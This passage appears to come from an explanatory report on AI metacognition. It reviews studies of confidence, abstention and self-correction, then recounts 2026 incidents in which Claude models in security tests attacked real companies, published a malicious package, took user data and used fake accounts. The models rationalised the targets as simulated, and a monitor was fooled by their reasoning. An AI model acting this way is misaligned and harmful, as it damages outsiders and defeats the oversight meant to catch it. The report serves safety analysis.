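| Mistral, mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3, trivia | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3, common sense | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3, mathematics | 0.59 | 0.95 |

On the common-sense questions, Mistral judged its own answers less accurately than chance, although a probe of its internal states separated right answers from wrong ones very well. The probe worked best on the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On Mistral's trivia answers, the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.71 when the probe read the last token of the reply instead. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) examines the key words of both the question and the answer to find where these signals come from.

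Some of the same information is available without a probe. The probabilities that Llama 3 gave to the tokens of its mathematical answers predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.89. The probe also needed a large set of the model's own answers marked by someone else, which the model doesn't have in use. The experiment therefore shows that the information can be recovered, but not that the model can do so itself.

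The probes also transferred poorly. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one set of questions and tested it on another, it rarely did better than a method that used only the output probabilities. The exceptions were mostly pairs of sets that required similar skills, such as recalling facts. An error detector trained on familiar work may therefore fail on unfamiliar work, where detection matters most. For example, a probe trained on the grid AI's past forecasting errors might give no warning about the household batteries.

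Orgad and colleagues then had the models answer each trivia question 30 times and trained further probes to recognise the pattern of answers. The probes were good at identifying questions on which a model gave more than ten different answers (AUC 0.84 to 0.90), but much worse at identifying those on which it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time (AUC 0.59 to 0.67). Repeating the question cannot expose these systematic errors, and this evidence suggests that the models' internal states contain only a weak signal of them.

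But even some of these errors could be corrected. Using a probe to choose among Mistral's 30 answers raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some kinds of question. The kinds that improved most included questions to which Mistral usually gave the same wrong answer but had given the right one at least once. Its internal states favoured the right answer to these questions even though it usually gave the wrong one.

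### Confidence and changes of mind

A model's confidence affects whether it sticks to an answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then gave it the answer and accuracy rating of a second model and let it answer again. The second model was invented, which let the researchers choose both its answer and its rating. They showed Gemma its own first answer in half of the trials and replaced it with "xx" in the rest.

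They measured confidence from the probability that Gemma gave to the letter it chose. These raw probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers rescaled them. If the raw scores of two options differ by $g$, the confidence in the higher one is

$$C = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/\tau}},$$

where τ is a constant that the researchers chose to make confidence match accuracy on other questions. For Gemma, τ was 3.3. A difference of 4 gives a confidence of 98% without rescaling (τ = 1) but 77% with it. The resulting figure is well calibrated, but only because the researchers had the right answers to calibrate it with.

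When its first answer was hidden and it received no advice, Gemma changed its answer less often the more confident it had been. When advice contradicted its first answer, Gemma nearly always switched below a sharp confidence threshold and mostly kept its answer above it.

An ideal reasoner would use Bayes' theorem to decide whether to change its answer. Suppose it has confidence $C$ in its answer and an adviser with accuracy $a$ picks the other one. The odds that the first answer is right become $C(1-a)$ to $(1-C)a$, so the reasoner should switch only if $a$ is greater than $C$. Gemma switched much more readily than an ideal reasoner would.

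| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Ideal threshold for switching | Gemma's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser that is right half the time on two-option questions is no better than chance. Yet when such an adviser disagreed, Gemma abandoned most answers in which it had less than 77% confidence. Overall, contrary advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it by nearly the right amount.

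When Gemma could see its first answer, contrary advice changed that answer 39% of the time, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden. With no advice, it never changed a visible answer. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points, although the answer gave it no new evidence. Larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, were also more likely to keep answers they could see.

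Gemma's confidence thus guided its behaviour, but an irrelevant detail of the prompt changed how strongly it did so. This is a problem for self-monitoring, because a model that rereads its own work normally sees its earlier answer. If the grid AI reviewed its own switching plan, it might become more confident in the plan just because it had written it.

### When models decline to answer

A model uses information about its possible errors more directly when it declines to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They first made the models choose an answer, which provided a measure of confidence, and later repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain.

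GPT-4o answered 637 questions correctly when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it abstained on 566 of 1,000 questions, answered 300 correctly and got 134 wrong. Its earlier confidence predicted whether it would abstain about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or wording, or how easy it was to look up. When its confidence was 77%, GPT-4o was about equally likely to answer or abstain.

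GPT-4o did not choose those abstentions very well. They prevented 229 wrong answers but also 337 right ones, so they were worthwhile only if a wrong answer did about one and a half times as much harm as a right answer did good. On a separate set of questions, the researchers' measure of GPT-4o's confidence had an AUC of 0.90, so a simple cut-off on that measure should have sorted the questions much better than GPT-4o did. The prompt may also have encouraged too much caution, because it warned that some questions might have no correct option when all of them did.

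To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers changed the internal states of Gemma 3 27B. They chose 50 questions that it had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, and subtracted its average internal state on the low-confidence questions from its average on the high-confidence ones. While the model worked on 500 other questions, they added this difference to its internal states to raise its confidence or subtracted it to lower it. Abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions that Gemma answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, because it answered more questions that it would otherwise have skipped.

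This is good evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but it does not show that confidence alone does. The researchers sorted the questions by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining. The difference they added may therefore have contained a general tendency to abstain as well as doubt about the answer. They estimate that about two-thirds of the effect came from shifting probability between the answers and abstention, and about a quarter from changing the rule that links confidence to abstention. But the first estimate also includes the probability of abstaining, which is very close to the behaviour the estimate is meant to explain.

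In the last part of the experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. GPT-4o responded to both the threshold and its confidence, but not in the way the instruction required. If $C$ is its confidence in per cent, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

$$T_{50} = 1.80\,C - 97.6.$$

When GPT-4o was told to answer if its confidence was above 46%, it abstained half the time even at 80% confidence. With the threshold at 80%, it would have needed about 99% confidence to answer half the time. Of the four models, only one, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave its own confidence and the threshold about equal weight.

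### Penalties that do not change behaviour

A system should abstain more readily when mistakes are more serious. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this by stating a penalty in the prompt. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points and an abstention scored 0. A model with confidence $c$ should answer only if its expected score is at least zero:

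$$c - (1-c)\lambda \ge 0, \quad\text{or}\quad c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

The model should therefore answer only if its confidence is at least 50% when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, 91% when it is 10, and 99% when it is 100. With 80% confidence and a penalty of 100, answering would lose 19.2 points on average.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. The tests used penalties from 0.1 to 100 points and three sets of questions, from school mathematics to a very difficult test called Humanity's Last Exam. The models' stated confidence also changed little with the penalty, and telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports a similar result for 11 leading models, including on medical questions, with penalties between 1 and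 100. In some cases a higher penalty made the answers less accurate without making the model abstain more.

Wang and colleagues also applied the formula outside the models. They removed every answer for which the model's stated confidence was below the required level, then recalculated the scores. These are some of their results on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more and scaled by the size of the penalty.

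| Model | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Score with the model's own decisions | Score with the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.50 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 0.58 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 0.48 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85% | 0.74 | −0.795 | −0.115 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning | 76% | 0.47 | −0.610 | −0.033 |

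The formula raised every model's score, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the models' stated confidence is useful but the models do not use it. The results in the table are weaker evidence for this than they look, because a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0, higher than any score in the table. Much of the gain may therefore have come just from answering less. The formula also raised scores on easier sets of questions, which is stronger evidence because always abstaining there would forfeit many points.

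These results seem to conflict with those of Kumaran and colleagues, who found that the version of GPT-4o they tested abstained too much. One difference is that Kumaran and colleagues gave the model the threshold directly, whereas a model in the penalty experiments had to derive it from the scoring rule and then apply it.

The wording of the prompt also strongly affects how often models abstain. The instruction that worked for GPT-4o produced abstention rates below 5% in Gemma 3 27B at most thresholds, so the researchers wrote 20 paraphrases and chose the one that made Gemma abstain most reliably. They left out of the analysis a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, which abstained on only 4% of questions when it was free to choose. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews further evidence that how a prompt offers abstention can matter more than the stakes. In one study it covers, an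 explicit instruction to answer "I don't know" made Llama 3 8B stop answering most questions. Models in that study also responded much more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors.

The same review describes attempts to train the behaviour directly. Reinforcement learning with the confidence threshold in the prompt left one set of models insensitive to that threshold, and another model learned to abstain on everything. Models trained separately for each penalty did better, and at high penalties they beat an external cut-off on confidence. A developer can thus train a sensible policy for one known level of risk, but training a single model to adjust to whatever level it is given has been harder. The grid AI would need to adjust this way, since a wrong forecast might lose a little money one day and black out a hospital the next.

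### Stated confidence

The same experiments show that stated confidence can be far from accuracy on difficult questions. In the table above, Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89%, and its calibration error was 0.50, or about 50 percentage points. The test is one of the hardest available, and models may be much better calibrated on ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that found reasonable calibration across a range of models and datasets. The newest model in the table is from December 2025, so these figures may not hold for the leading models of autumn 2026.

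Reasoning before answering improved DeepSeek V3.2's self-assessment but not its decisions. Its calibration error fell from 0.74 to 0.47, and its stated confidence became better at ranking its answers. But its decisions agreed with the ideal rule in only 12% of cases, down from 18% without reasoning.

Training can also make calibration worse. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to its answers were well calibrated after its first stage of training, but less so after post-training, the refinement that follows. This result does not cover the confidence a model expresses in words. One possible cause of the decline is scoring that rewards guessing.

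A model's stated confidence carries some information that its output probabilities do not. In the 2026 experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, each model saw a question and its own earlier answer and rated its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings correlated only weakly with the output probabilities and were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet they helped to predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers controlled for the probabilities.

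In Gemma 3 27B, the researchers could predict both measures from the internal state just before the model answered, and they concluded that each measure captures part of a richer representation of confidence. But that internal state was poor at predicting whether the answer would be right, with an AUC of 0.59. The probes of Orgad and colleagues did far better when applied to the answer itself, though on different models and questions. A model may therefore have better information about an error after making it than before, which is useful only if it checks its answer before acting.

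### Can models observe their own internal states?

A model can report its confidence accurately without examining its own internal state. It could have learned from its training data that systems like it do badly on obscure facts, and report low confidence whenever a question looks obscure. To rule this out, researchers need to make a change inside the model that it could not infer from the text.

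Agolli describes an experiment of this kind by Lindsey (2025), who added the internal pattern for a known concept to a model's states and then asked the model about those states. Since Lindsey had chosen the concept, he could tell whether a report was correct. The most capable models succeeded on about 20% of trials under the best conditions, so a monitor with that success rate would miss about four in five such changes. Lindsey concluded that failures of introspection remain the norm. Noticing an added concept also differs from noticing a mistake, because a false belief is part of the model's own computation and the added pattern is not.

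In a study that Agolli also summarises, Binder and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict their own behaviour and compared them with other models trained on records of the same behaviour. If the first group had learned only from the records, both groups should have predicted equally well. The models predicting themselves did better, but only on simple tasks. This suggests that they drew on something the others lacked, but it gives little reason to expect that a model could foresee its own failures on long or unfamiliar work.

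### Self-correction without outside feedback

Asking a model to check its work can make the work worse. Suppose a model is right with probability $p$. A review corrects a share $f$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $s$ of its right ones. Its accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-p)f - ps.$$

A review that corrects 30% of a model's errors but makes 5% of its right answers wrong lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points if the model was right 90% of the time. If the model was right 60% of the time, the same review raises accuracy by 9 points. At a given correction rate, the more accurate the model is, the smaller the share of right answers a review can make wrong before it lowers accuracy.

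*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2024) found that the models of the time sometimes became less accurate when asked to review their reasoning without being told whether it was right. Earlier studies had reported more encouraging results, partly because they used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising.

In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Tsui placed the same errors either in a user's message or in the model's own output. Models often corrected the error in the user's message but continued from it when it appeared in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" after the error made them correct it much more often, so in many cases they could find the mistake but did not check for it. This may partly explain why reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement to reconsider their own steps, are better at correcting themselves.

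An experiment in a 2025 study by Kumaran and colleagues shows that a model can often, but not always, recognize a wrong answer presented as its own. They asked a model which of two numbers was even, a task chosen because the model should always get it right, and then replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the false answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers, so it was clearly not just copying what it saw. It still kept the false answer about a quarter of the time, even though it could answer the question perfectly, perhaps partly because a fictitious adviser supported the wrong answer in some trials.

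Models can have difficulty revising a belief even when they receive new information. The survey *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark called Belief-R, on which many models did not reliably update their conclusions. Models that updated more readily when they should also tended to update when they should not. After a report that line 12 is damaged, the grid AI might correct the line's capacity but not change a plan that relied on the old figure.

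### Do language models have any metacognition?

Some researchers deny that language models monitor themselves at all. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, write that these models "lack metacognition entirely". They argue that a model has no internal monitor for uncertainty or likely error, that "I'm not sure" is just a phrase it has learned, and that the model must always produce an answer. Amiri Golilarz, Penchala and Rahimi (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, also argue that models cannot tell their reliable outputs from their unreliable ones. Both papers argue from how the models work and report no new experiments.

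The experiments contradict most of these claims. Orgad and colleagues could identify likely errors from models' internal states, and both studies by Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence predicts behaviour. A model's stated confidence is also connected to its internal state, since researchers could partly predict one from the other. The four models in the 2026 study also declined to answer between 27% and 82% of questions when they were free to do so.

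A defender of the stronger claim could reply that none of this amounts to self-monitoring. Every system that predicts the next token must assign probabilities, and abstaining by choosing option 5 is another prediction. On this view, a model's confidence is like a thermometer reading, which varies with the temperature without the thermometer monitoring anything. The best evidence against this is that a model's rating of its own earlier answer helps predict whether it will abstain, even after accounting for the output probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues say this is consistent with a separate self-evaluation process but does not prove that one exists.

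How much this objection matters depends on the definition of metacognition. Burnell and colleagues define it by what a system accomplishes, and by that standard present models have a weak form of it. If metacognition requires a second process that inspects the first, it is still unclear whether present models have it. The functional definition is more useful for correcting errors, because a signal that reliably stopped the grid AI before a bad switching decision would protect the line regardless of how the signal was produced.

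Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a stronger case when they say that people adjust to what is at stake and models do not. The experiments with penalties largely support them, although training a model for a particular penalty can change its behaviour. Akinrele and colleagues describe self-monitoring in present systems as limited rather than absent, which fits the evidence better. The limits are most serious for errors a model makes consistently, because neither its internal states nor its repeated answers give much sign of them.

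## What happened when AI agents took real systems for a simulation?

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests that nobody had meant to connect to the internet. In each case the model treated what it found as part of the test. Anthropic first blamed the test set-up and the models' false belief, which they arguably had reasonable grounds to hold. Six weeks later it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards carrying on.

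### The four incidents

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and must break into a machine to retrieve hidden information, called the flag. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt stated that the model had no internet access and set no limits on where it could look. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. They also ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's products, because the aim was to measure their capabilities. That report, published on 30 July, covered three incidents, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth in September.

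Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all of which Anthropic believes belonged to security companies that scan new packages. The model used login details leaked by one of them to enter that company's live database. Early in the run, it wrote in its chain of thought that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the authorities that certified its connections and partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. The authorities and the date were genuine. When the scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted parts of the simulation.

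After about 1,800 actions against its fictional target, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with a nearly identical name. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the names matched and it could reach the site. It attacked the company in four separate runs, and the fact that the target was real never made it stop. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.

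An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target machine when the test environment automatically shut that machine down after 24 hours. The model used about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether the internet it could reach was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica, took the neighbouring machines for other contestants' targets, and broke into one. Near the end it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of bounds and stopped.

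The fourth incident happened in January, before the others. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it from quitting. It tried to quit seven more times during the run, and in the meantime it broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information. The model never described the environment as simulated in its reasoning. It treated the machines as part of the exercise in 87% of passages and raised the possibility that they belonged to someone outside the exercise in 1%.

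No model worked with other agents, tried to hide what it had done or pursued any goal besides the flag. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

### Why Anthropic changed its account

The July report described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that security tests often include realistic details, so such details did not prove that a target was real. It also described the behavior of the research model, the newest of the three it covered, as somewhat encouraging because that model had stopped without being told to.

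A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported preliminary findings of motivated reasoning and recklessness in the models. It did not determine whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real. It also said the set-up had contributed, because the prompt contained a false statement about internet access and one fictional target shared its name with a real website.

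The September assessment kept both findings. It called the first biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is doing. The second, recklessness, is a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. Anthropic also conceded that in July it had based strong claims about Claude's beliefs on what Claude said it believed.

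Anthropic still thinks none of the incidents would have occurred if the tests had been properly isolated. An open connection could let a model reach a real company, but it doesn't explain why the model kept attacking.

### How fresh copies read the same evidence

Anthropic's researchers tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet by showing the outputs of its actions during the incident, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled the outputs as real only three times, in about 1% of its actions. It had described them as simulated in 72% of cases and had not addressed the question in the other 27%.

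This comparison probably makes the bias look larger than it was. The researchers asked the copies directly whether each output was real, but nobody asked Mythos 5 during the run. The copies also saw each output without the preceding context, which included the statement that there was no internet access. Someone who has good reason to expect a simulation should demand more evidence before concluding that it is real. In terms of odds, Bayes' theorem gives

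$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}{P(\text{sim}\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)} = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{sim})}\times\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(e_i\mid\text{real})}{P(e_i\mid\text{sim})},$$

if the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose the prompt justifies odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each output is twice as likely on the real internet. After one output, a fair reasoner would still be 98% confident that it was in a simulation. After seven, it would think the real internet slightly more likely, and after ten it would be about 91% confident that the internet was real. So it could reasonably have dismissed the first few signs, but Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions and never changed its conclusion.

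The outputs were not really independent, because one simulation, if elaborate enough, would explain them all. Mythos 5 reasoned this way when it found many real websites and called its surroundings "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". But the more elaborate the simulation would have to be, the less likely it is that anyone built it for a security test.

The research model is a fairer comparison because it was considering at the time whether the system was real. During that period, it treated 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, while a separate copy treated 66% of the same evidence that way. When the researchers replayed the period, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation. Some of its evidence did suggest a simulation. For example, a well-known public file store was missing, and some replies came back implausibly fast.

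### What it took to stop the models

The researchers then went to points partway through the transcripts, changed what the models had just read or written, and restarted the models from there. If a false belief had caused the attacks, evidence against that belief should have reduced them.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the package | Added signs that the internet was real | It said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but acted outside the test as often as before, about 45% of the time |
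| Mythos 5 | Added an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet | It never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one |
| Research model, on seeing a real company's name | Inserted a statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | It stopped in 100% of replays, up from 5.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company had existed for years | It went on to access or attack the company's system in 67% of replays, compared with 69% without the record |
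| Opus 4.7 | Added a banner stating that access was not permitted | It did so in 23% of replays, and almost always only read data |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note prohibiting access | It stopped in every replay |

An unambiguous statement that the systems were real stopped Mythos 5 from publishing the package. Weaker evidence, across a wide range of strengths, changed what it said without changing what it did. Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real, so further proof of this made no difference to its actions, but evidence that it lacked permission did.

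Replays of the research model's run undermine the encouragement Anthropic drew from it in July. When researchers replayed up to ten actions from the point where the model had recognised the company, it stopped in only 5.5% of replays. If each stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

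The models may have persisted partly because the replays began partway through an attack, with the earlier actions in front of them. Without a reminder to leave alone any system that its task did not name, Mythos 5 never stopped. When the reminder was the last thing it had read, it stopped at once in 90% of replays. When it had taken three turns since the reminder, it stopped in 40%.

### Was it reckless even if it believed the simulation story?

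Mythos 5's conduct was reckless even by its own estimate of the danger. In the transcript, the researchers asked for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to between 1 and 2%.

Suppose publishing the package gains one unit if the internet is simulated and loses *L* units if it is real. With a probability *p* that it is real, publishing is worthwhile only if

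$$(1-p) - pL > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad L < \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

If there was a 5% chance that the systems were real, going ahead was justified only if the harm to real companies would be less than 19 times as bad as failing one exercise. At 1%, the limit is 99 times. Few people would consider the harm from attacking strangers' computers that small. The model could also have checked first, but after reaching the real internet, it never systematically tested whether what it had reached was real. However, the model gave these probabilities only in reply to questions inserted afterwards, so they may not have affected its original decision, which weakens this argument.

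That exchange was typical. When Mythos 5 admitted that it might cause harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7% of the time.

The model's answers also depended on when it was asked. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged a possible effect on the real world in about 88% of answers. This fell to about 15% some 200 actions later, and to nearly zero when it published the package. It then jumped to about 40% after the software condensed the model's long history into a summary for the second time. The summary contained no new evidence about the internet, so the change must have come from how the model's own record was presented to it. The model also admitted possible harm more often in a note it was told the operators would not read (27%, compared with 13%). Anthropic treats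 this as weak evidence that the model suppressed its concerns.

The researchers also examined the model's internal states using tools that translate them into words, though these translations can be false. In 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, they found an internal signal that the environment was real. Anthropic considers this evidence too weak to support a conclusion on its own, which is reasonable given how little even successful experiments on introspection have established.

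### Replicating the behaviour in a simulation

Four incidents are too few to measure a tendency, so Anthropic built a simulated version of the test in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. The researchers counted a run as severely harmful if the model did something like faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Out of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82%, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

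The two newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but the results do not show steady improvement from one model to the next. The rate was 21% of runs for Opus 4.6 and 22% for Opus 4.7, which are older models, and only 12% for Sonnet 5, so Mythos 5 looks like an outlier.

The rates are hard to interpret. An automated program played the rest of the world and tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Nobody knows how often an impossible task with unclear permissions arises in real work. The most serious limitation is that this internet was simulated. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but reasoned that the people it met were bots or actors. A model that treats strangers badly only in simulations does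 no damage, but these incidents give little confidence that it can tell a simulation from the real world.

### Where the bias may have come from

Many of Claude's training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will often be right during training. Anthropic suggests that its models may therefore tend to assume this whenever they are uncertain. This would be an ordinary case of distribution shift. The direct evidence for this explanation is thin. In about 0.025% of its reinforcement-learning episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that the setting was simulated, and it did so less often as training went on.

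The evidence about what reduces the bias is better. A few of Anthropic's early training exercises made a task impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and another without them. It released the version without them because employees found it more usable and its slightly worse results on alignment tests were within the usual variation. Researchers later continued training a checkpoint from the middle of the process with a wider set of such exercises. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, the resulting model averaged about 2.8 and Mythos 5 about 4.1. Anthropic now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake that stemmed from imperfect information, and its tests before release had not revealed the problem.

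### A persuaded monitor and a missed incident

Anthropic also checked whether its existing monitors would have noticed. One of them uses Opus 4.8 to check transcripts afterward for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the mistaken reasoning in Mythos 5's chain of thought that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the chain of thought and left the inputs, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

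But hiding the reasoning would not always help. The same monitor caught the research model's incident largely because the model had noticed the harm it was doing and written about it. The actions and results alone did not raise an alarm.

Anthropic's first search for incidents, which relied on AI agents, also had a gap. It covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet, but it left out some others with internet access. Anthropic found the January incident among those only in August, while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is much stronger evidence that there are no others, but Claude did the second stage of the review and could have been persuaded in the same way as the monitor.

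### Independent evidence and similar cases

METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to a wide range of transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks such an inquiry should establish, among other things, how an agent's reasoning developed, whether it would have done worse under other conditions, and whether the cause lay in its training. METR's other work on Anthropic from the same autumn does not answer these questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on that August document, and a November report on how AI speeds up Anthropic's research is separate from the incident inquiry (The Indian Express,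 *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). The detailed findings on the four incidents therefore come from Anthropic itself.

In a closely related incident in late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most severe case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but he refused.

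A false statement about internet access cannot explain this case, but the model's reasoning was similar. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the model abandoned an attack already under way in 2% of Anthropic's replays, and in only 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. The model described the project's maintainers as part of the simulation while treating other users in the same conversation as real people.

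Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript, compared with between 0 and 13% for three other models. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less pronounced problems in models from other companies. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they recognised that they were being tested.

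Other developers have had related failures. Kumari lists an incident involving Meta's Muse Spark among those that exposed weak test environments. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions in a study of internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An honest mistake seems less likely for the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July than for the Claude models, because the OpenAI agents first exploited an unknown flaw to get out of their test environment, while the Claude models used a connection that was already open.

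### Honest and motivated mistakes

Suppose operators tell the grid AI that it is connected to a simulator, and it cuts power to a real town. If nothing it received suggested the town was real, it made an honest mistake. If it received ten signs that the town was real and explained each one away because that let it finish the job, the mistake was motivated. In both cases, the log might show the same sentence about a simulator followed by the same command to the same switch.

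In the experiments on Mythos 5, fresh copies of the model could read the evidence correctly, so it did not simply lack the concept or the knowledge. When added evidence changed what the model said but not what it did, this suggested recklessness more than bias, since a fair-minded reasoner that cared little about strangers would behave the same way. Neither result proves that a drive to finish the task caused the misreading, because momentum could also have caused it. Gemma became more confident in an answer merely because it could see that it had already given it, even though it had nothing to gain.

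A more direct test would keep the evidence the same and change which conclusion let the model continue. Anthropic came closest when it told the research model that it could, without penalty, end a task it was unable to complete. The model then always gave up within four turns of losing its target. This suggests that having no way to quit the task helped cause the attack, although the experiment measured whether the model quit, not how it interpreted the evidence.

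The right fix depends on whether the system made an honest mistake or interpreted the evidence to suit its task. More information corrects an honest mistake, but a system that interprets evidence to suit its task can take in a good deal of information without changing its behavior. What such a system is trying to do affects what it detects, so detecting an error and having a reason to avoid it are no longer separate conditions.

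Opus 4.7 shows a third possibility, negligence. When asked whether it had permission to access the company's system, it answered yes 75% of the time. But when asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company, it acknowledged every time that it had none. It had enough information to find the error, but it raised that question unprompted in only 1.5% of replays.

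## Which errors does a system have no incentive to avoid?

A system has no incentive to avoid an error that does not count against it under the standard that guides its choices. The damage may fall on others, or training may have left the error unpenalised. The objective itself may be wrong, so that the result is not an error by that standard. Other errors produce no feedback, so training cannot teach a system to avoid them.

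### Harm that falls on others

juggins's examples of accidents are externalised harms. A superintelligence attempting something very hard might release a lethal pathogen or destabilise the environment, and either could kill people without damaging the AI. It would take care not to destroy its own computers, but it would have no similar reason to protect human lungs or harvests unless its objective gave people some weight.

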